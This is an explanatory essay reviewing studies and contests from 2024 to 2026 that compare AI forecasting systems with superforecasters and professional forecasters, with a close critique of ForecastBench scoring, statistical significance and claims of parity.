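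Models may also use news badly. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that recent news improved some forecasts and worsened others, for instance when a model gave too much weight to rumours or the latest events. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) compared giving models only the latest news item with giving them every item since an earlier forecast. The longer history did not consistently help, and some models seemed to give old and new items equal weight.

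A better search method might have helped. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports far better results when a model can choose each search after reading the results of the last one, which neither of Chen's papers allowed. But the search method cannot explain why news helped in one paper and not in the other, since both used the same one.

### One model against a group

In October 2025, the forum user aog commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025). Aog thought it somewhat unfair to compare one model's forecast with the median of a group of superforecasters, since a group usually beats its typical member, and suggested comparing one model with one superforecaster, or a group of models with a group of people.

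The objection applies equally to the 2024 results. Claude matched the combined forecast of about 49 members of the public on each question, so it was probably more accurate than most of them individually.

The team also gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro news and three prompts each, written by superforecasters, and combined the nine forecasts in three ways. The combinations scored between 0.155 and 0.157 on the full question set, no better than the same models scored individually with news and the scratchpad prompt (0.147 to 0.154).

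These scores are strange when broken down by question type. The combined forecasts scored about 0.07 on market questions, far better than the individual models' 0.114 to 0.129. On dataset questions they scored about 0.243, far worse than the individual models' 0.166 to 0.190 and close to the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%. Combining forecasts would not normally produce this pattern, but missing forecasts could, because the team filled gaps with 50% on dataset questions and the crowd's forecast on market questions. This is a guess, since the paper does not mention any gaps in the combined forecasts, but it is still a reason not to rely on the result.

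In a smaller, more informative test in the appendix, the three models scored 0.178, 0.207 and 0.214 on the Berkeley questions, an average of 0.200. The best way of combining them scored 0.194. That gain of about 0.006 is much smaller than the 0.026 by which Claude trailed the superforecasters on ForecastBench, so a group of 2024 models would probably still have lost to the group of superforecasters. The paper gives no scores for individual superforecasters, so whether Claude could beat a typical one working alone remains open.

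### Projections

Karger and colleagues also estimated how much models would have to improve to match the superforecasters. They compared models' forecasting scores with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Models with higher ratings tended to forecast better. By extending this trend, the researchers estimated that a model would match the superforecasters at a rating of 1406, with a 95% interval from 1346 to 1633.

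They repeated the analysis with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. On the fitted line, the Brier score improves by about 0.028 for every tenfold increase in compute and reaches the superforecasters' score at 6.49 × 10²⁶ operations. The interval runs from 9.69 × 10²⁵ to 8.65 × 10²⁸, a nearly 900-fold range. The relationship was only marginally significant (p = 0.046), and the reported statistics imply that it was based on about nine models.

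Each trend accounts for less than half of the variation in the models' scores. Neither projection gives a date, and both assume that a pattern among models available in 2024 will hold for better ones, including models that developers improve by means other than more compute.

### Why the two papers' scores cannot be compared

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 0.122 on ForecastBench does not show that it forecasts better than the Berkeley system, which scored 0.179, or the human crowd in the Berkeley paper, which scored 0.149, because scores on the two tests are not directly comparable. Claude 2.1, an older model, took both tests with a scratchpad prompt and no news. It scored 0.215 on the Berkeley questions and 0.163 on ForecastBench's human set. That difference of 0.052 is larger than the gap of 0.030 between the Berkeley system and the crowd.

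Nearly all of Claude 2.1's apparent improvement was on market questions, where it scored 0.109, although these came from mostly the same platforms as the Berkeley questions. Provisional scoring probably explains some of the improvement, since it leaves out the unavoidable part of the error. The market questions may also have been easier, with more outcomes already close to certain.

The human standards also differ. Halawi and colleagues compared their system with the platforms' crowds, while ForecastBench compared Claude with superforecasters, who could see a crowd forecast before giving their own. The Berkeley system's deficit of 0.030 and Claude's deficit of 0.026 therefore don't measure the same gap. Running the Berkeley system on ForecastBench would have allowed a direct comparison, but the ForecastBench team reused only its prompt and news search, not the fine-tuned model.

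## Whether AI now forecasts as well as the best humans

After ForecastBench, Chen went back to building forecasting systems, this time on a narrow subject. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, written with four colleagues and published at NeurIPS 2025, is about predicting which of two research ideas will work better before anyone tests them. Meanwhile the Forecasting Research Institute, Metaculus and others kept comparing AI systems with skilled human forecasters on questions about the wider world, in work Chen did not co-author. In those comparisons, the human lead has shrunk until it is hard to detect.

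### Predicting research results

In one example from the paper, the task is to predict which of two methods for jailbreaking a chatbot (getting it to break its own rules) wins on more of three benchmarks. The team used a language model to extract ideas and results from conference papers. They paired only ideas tested in the same paper, because test conditions vary between papers. They ended up with 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Every test pair included at least one idea published after June 2024, the knowledge cut-off of their base model, GPT-4.1.

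Like the Berkeley system, theirs combines retrieval with fine-tuning. It searches for earlier papers on related ideas and, after each search, determines whether to run another. On 600 of the pairs, GPT-4.1 was right 42.0% of the time without retrieval, 38.8% with the papers' abstracts and 53.0% with summaries of the full papers.

The Berkeley team fine-tuned GPT-4 on written reasoning and warned that training on outcomes alone can damage calibration. In this study, however, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on outcomes alone raised its accuracy from about 51% to 77%, while fine-tuning it on its own written reasoning left it at 48%. The researchers suspect that a model starting near chance writes reasoning too poor to learn from. Their test measured only whether answers were right or wrong, so it would not have detected any harm to calibration.

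The team describes models without this training as no better than random guessing, which slightly understates their performance. Each pair was put to a model twice, once in each order, and inconsistent answers counted as wrong, so a model answering at random each time would be right on only 25% of pairs.

Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing judged 45 pairs, with five people judging each pair. Their majority vote was right on 48.9% of the pairs, while the system was right on 64.4%. The best expert on each topic, chosen with hindsight, was right on 60.0%. Experts sided with the majority 75% of the time, only slightly more than the 69% expected from five people flipping coins.

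The system's lead was 29 correct answers to 22, or about 1.5 standard errors if the two sets of answers are independent, though the authors call it a large margin. The 77% accuracy on the full test set is much more reliable. Published methods usually beat the older methods in the same paper, so a system could do well just by picking the newer idea, but this system's accuracy was about the same whether or not the newer idea had won. The team also tested 289 other shortcuts proposed by a language model. Accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs where the shortcut pointed to the right answer and 68.5% where it pointed to the wrong one, so the system may rely slightly on some of them.

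The last test used 33 pairs built from unpublished ideas, so leakage was impossible. The system got 21 right (63.6%), and random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time. A later paper, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), found that small fine-tuned models can match or beat leading general-purpose ones at this kind of task.

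### How ForecastBench changed

By October 2025 the institute had dropped combination questions from ForecastBench and changed the scoring. The superforecasters had answered one round of questions, in July 2024, and newer models were answering different questions that might be easier or harder. The institute therefore began subtracting an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score.

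A market question's difficulty is the crowd's Brier score on it. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 30% chance and it happens. The crowd scores 0.49, so the question counts as hard. A model that forecast 40% scores 0.36, and subtracting the difficulty gives −0.13, which is better than the crowd's 0. Dataset questions have no crowd forecast, so the institute estimates their difficulty from the scores of everyone who answered them, adjusting for how well those forecasters did on other questions. Two chess players who have never met can be ranked in a similar way, by their results against shared opponents.

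That October, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters scored 0.081 on the new scale, where lower is better, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The public's median forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd in a year. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year. If that linear trend continued, they would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

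GPT-4.5's score on market questions was less impressive than it looked, because its prompts included the crowd's forecasts (the "freeze values"). Its own forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those values, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted the crowd's number unchanged.

The institute also opened a leaderboard to outside teams, who could use search, fine-tuning or several models together. Cassi AI, a forecasting company, soon ranked near the top. Its design is much like the Berkeley pipeline, except that another model reads the reasoning behind the separate forecasts and produces the final one. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's January 2026 *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, a "crowd adjustment" improved Cassi's score by nearly 0.01.

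In March 2026 the institute started reporting results as a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

(1 − √Brier score) × 100%.

A forecaster who always answers 50% gets an index of 50%, and one with perfect foresight gets 100%. Superforecasters then scored 70.6%, and the best AI systems, from Cassi and Elon Musk's company xAI, scored 67.9%. When Harford (2026) wrote *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, the superforecasters' index was 68.9% and the best AI system's was 68.8%. He illustrates the scale with a forecaster who would score 68.9% by giving a 68.9% chance to every event that happened and a 31.1% chance to every event that didn't.

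The superforecasters' index score fell between March and the autumn because of how the institute calculates it, not because their forecasts got worse. The institute adds the average difficulty of all resolved questions back to each adjusted score, and that average changes over time, so scores are comparable only on the same date. Dominus calculates that the average for market questions rose by 37% between April and August 2026, which alone lowered the superforecasters' score from 80.3 to 75.6.

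### The claim of parity

The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. Cassi's system ranked first among the AI entries, and the institute could not statistically distinguish it from the superforecasters (p = 0.41). The same was true of two entries from xAI (p = 0.16 and 0.15) and one from Google DeepMind (p = 0.14). On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters, which no named AI system had done before. On an early leaderboard that covers only dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters.

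Each p-value is the probability of seeing a superforecaster lead at least as large as the measured one if the AI and the superforecasters were equally accurate. A high value means luck could easily explain the lead, but the test may also have been too imprecise to detect a real one. DeepMind's p-value of 0.14 is, if anything, weak evidence that the superforecasters were still better.

Dominus's figures are enough to calculate how imprecise the test is for market questions. In August, Cassi's forecasts beat the crowd by 0.022 on the Brier scale and the superforecasters' beat it by 0.017, so Cassi led by 0.005. Each lead over the crowd has a margin of error of about 0.017, which makes the margin on the difference between them about 0.024. Cassi's system could therefore be clearly better than the superforecasters, or worse by nearly 0.02, which is almost the whole gap the institute had reported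 for GPT-4.5.

Cassi is also the best of hundreds of entries, so its score probably reflects luck as well as skill, and the p-value doesn't account for that. The institute itself says the overlapping intervals fit parity better than an AI lead.

### The objections

Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasts, replied eight days later. It complained mainly that the AI systems keep improving while the human standard dates from July 2024. The institute had conceded in the announcement that its extrapolation "grows less reliable over time", and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Harford wrote that the institute was gathering more human forecasts, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

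Good Judgment does not expect a new round to settle much. It says superforecasters do best when they can discuss questions and update their forecasts, and the 2024 exercise allowed little updating. That did put them at a disadvantage, though the AI systems also get only one forecast on each market question. The company would prefer a continuing contest on questions chosen by people who have decisions to make.

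Good Judgment also disputes the significance of the market questions. The institute considers these the better test of human-like skill, since many concern one-off events for which base rates are little help. Good Judgment says that two of the institute's own examples, whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record, are effectively dataset questions. In April it had complained in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that the questions resolved by then were mostly those with the shortest horizons.

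Another objection is that the leading systems might be repeating the crowd's forecasts, as GPT-4.5 did. Dominus's analysis mostly answers this for Cassi. In August, a forecaster who copied every freeze value would have had an index of about 70.9 on market questions, while Cassi's was 76.6. Cassi's system may well start from the crowd's number, as some superforecasters did in 2024, but it must add something or have been lucky.

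Dominus's best-known figure is less reliable. He writes that 442 of the 527 entries he tested scored worse than the price they were given, and that none beat it once he corrected for running so many tests. However, he compared each entry with the crowd's forecast on the deadline, which is slightly more accurate than the price in the prompts (the freeze value), so some of the 442 may have matched or beaten the price they were given. Against the freeze value, Dominus finds that 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, or 75%, did no better than they would have by copying it. That count includes old and weak models, so it is little evidence of how the best models perform.

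Before the correction, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) both beat the crowd. Dominus thinks it fair to leave these two results uncorrected because other people had singled out both forecasters before he ran his tests. That reasoning holds for the superforecasters, whom the institute recruited before they had made any forecasts, but not for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out in July because it topped the leaderboard on largely the same questions that Dominus then used.

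Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve. An AI system, backtested from November 2024, matched the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025 they gave a cut a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system was, for a time, below 90%. They were right, but their Brier score of 0 was only slightly better than the 0.006 that a forecast of 92% would have earned. A forecaster who says 100% and is wrong scores 1, so it takes a long record to show that such confidence improves a forecaster's average score.

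### Bots against professionals

Since 2024, Metaculus has run a separate series of contests in which humans and machines answer the same new questions at about the same time, which avoids the main weakness of the ForecastBench comparison. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. It then compared the median forecast of the ten professionals with that of the ten best bots. It picked those bots by their results on the other questions, so any luck that helped a bot get picked did not also improve its results in the comparison.

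On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability for it. A score of zero means the two teams gave that outcome the same probability, and a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 18% less probability than the professionals did.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals | 95% interval |
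|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which gives a p-value of 0.935. The interval in the table is an approximation derived from that p-value. The gap was smaller in summer than in spring, but the summer estimate was less precise, and the change between the two was well within what chance could produce.

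The fall in the professionals' lead from 20 points to about one is real, since the intervals for Q2 2025 and spring 2026 are far apart. It is much less clear whether they still have any lead. The latest gap is not significant, but that doesn't show the lead is gone, because the gap in Q4 2024 was not significant either and the professionals won the next two contests easily.

Some results suggest that the professionals kept an edge in the spring. They did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, which is unlikely to be chance, though the bots tended to win by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals also outscored every individual bot, but by summer only four did.

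In July, Good Judgment had cited these contests as evidence that humans forecast better, saying that the professionals led "by a large margin". That was true of the results available then. Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026), the analysis of the spring contest, came out in September.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament open to anyone. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and a system from the company Preseen came third, according to the blogger Scott Alexander in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still under way, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, compares such results to exhibition matches and does not think they show that bots forecast as well as the best humans, even though he works with Preseen and would have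 reason to promote the results.

A Cup has only about fifty questions, and its rankings depend on luck and boldness as well as accuracy. The Economist covered the contest in September under the title *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In November, Alexander (2026) cited that report and the ForecastBench announcement in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* to support a stronger claim, that AI forecasters "equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. "Equal" is a reasonable guess from the Metaculus and ForecastBench results, but neither shows that AI reliably beats the best humans.

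### Questions that remain untested

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions that resolve within months and have already been worded precisely. ForecastBench has so far asked only yes-or-no questions, though the institute planned to add questions about ranges of numbers in autumn 2026. Many of its questions also come with a crowd forecast, which helps ordinary models a great deal. Dominus finds that the institute's own test models typically have an index of 68.1 on market questions when they see the crowd forecast and 51.5, little better than always answering 50%, when they do not. A company or ministry with its own question usually has no crowd forecast to consult. The specialised systems may cope much better because they can search for evidence, but ForecastBench does not test them on market questions without a crowd forecast.

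Decision-makers often want conditional forecasts, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won the next election. Alexander reports that the institute tested these in about late 2025. The models of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions, as if they had not fully grasped the idea. Researchers there told him they expect gradual improvement and think the models are still behind top superforecasters. The researchers are working on a benchmark that should measure the gap.

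A good conditional forecast can still mislead someone choosing a policy. A bad economy might help the Democrats win and then persist after the election, so a crash could be more likely if they win, even if their victory does nothing to cause it. A real election happens only once, so it is very hard to check a forecast of what the victory itself would change. The institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on Civilization, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it forward many times to see what difference the change makes.
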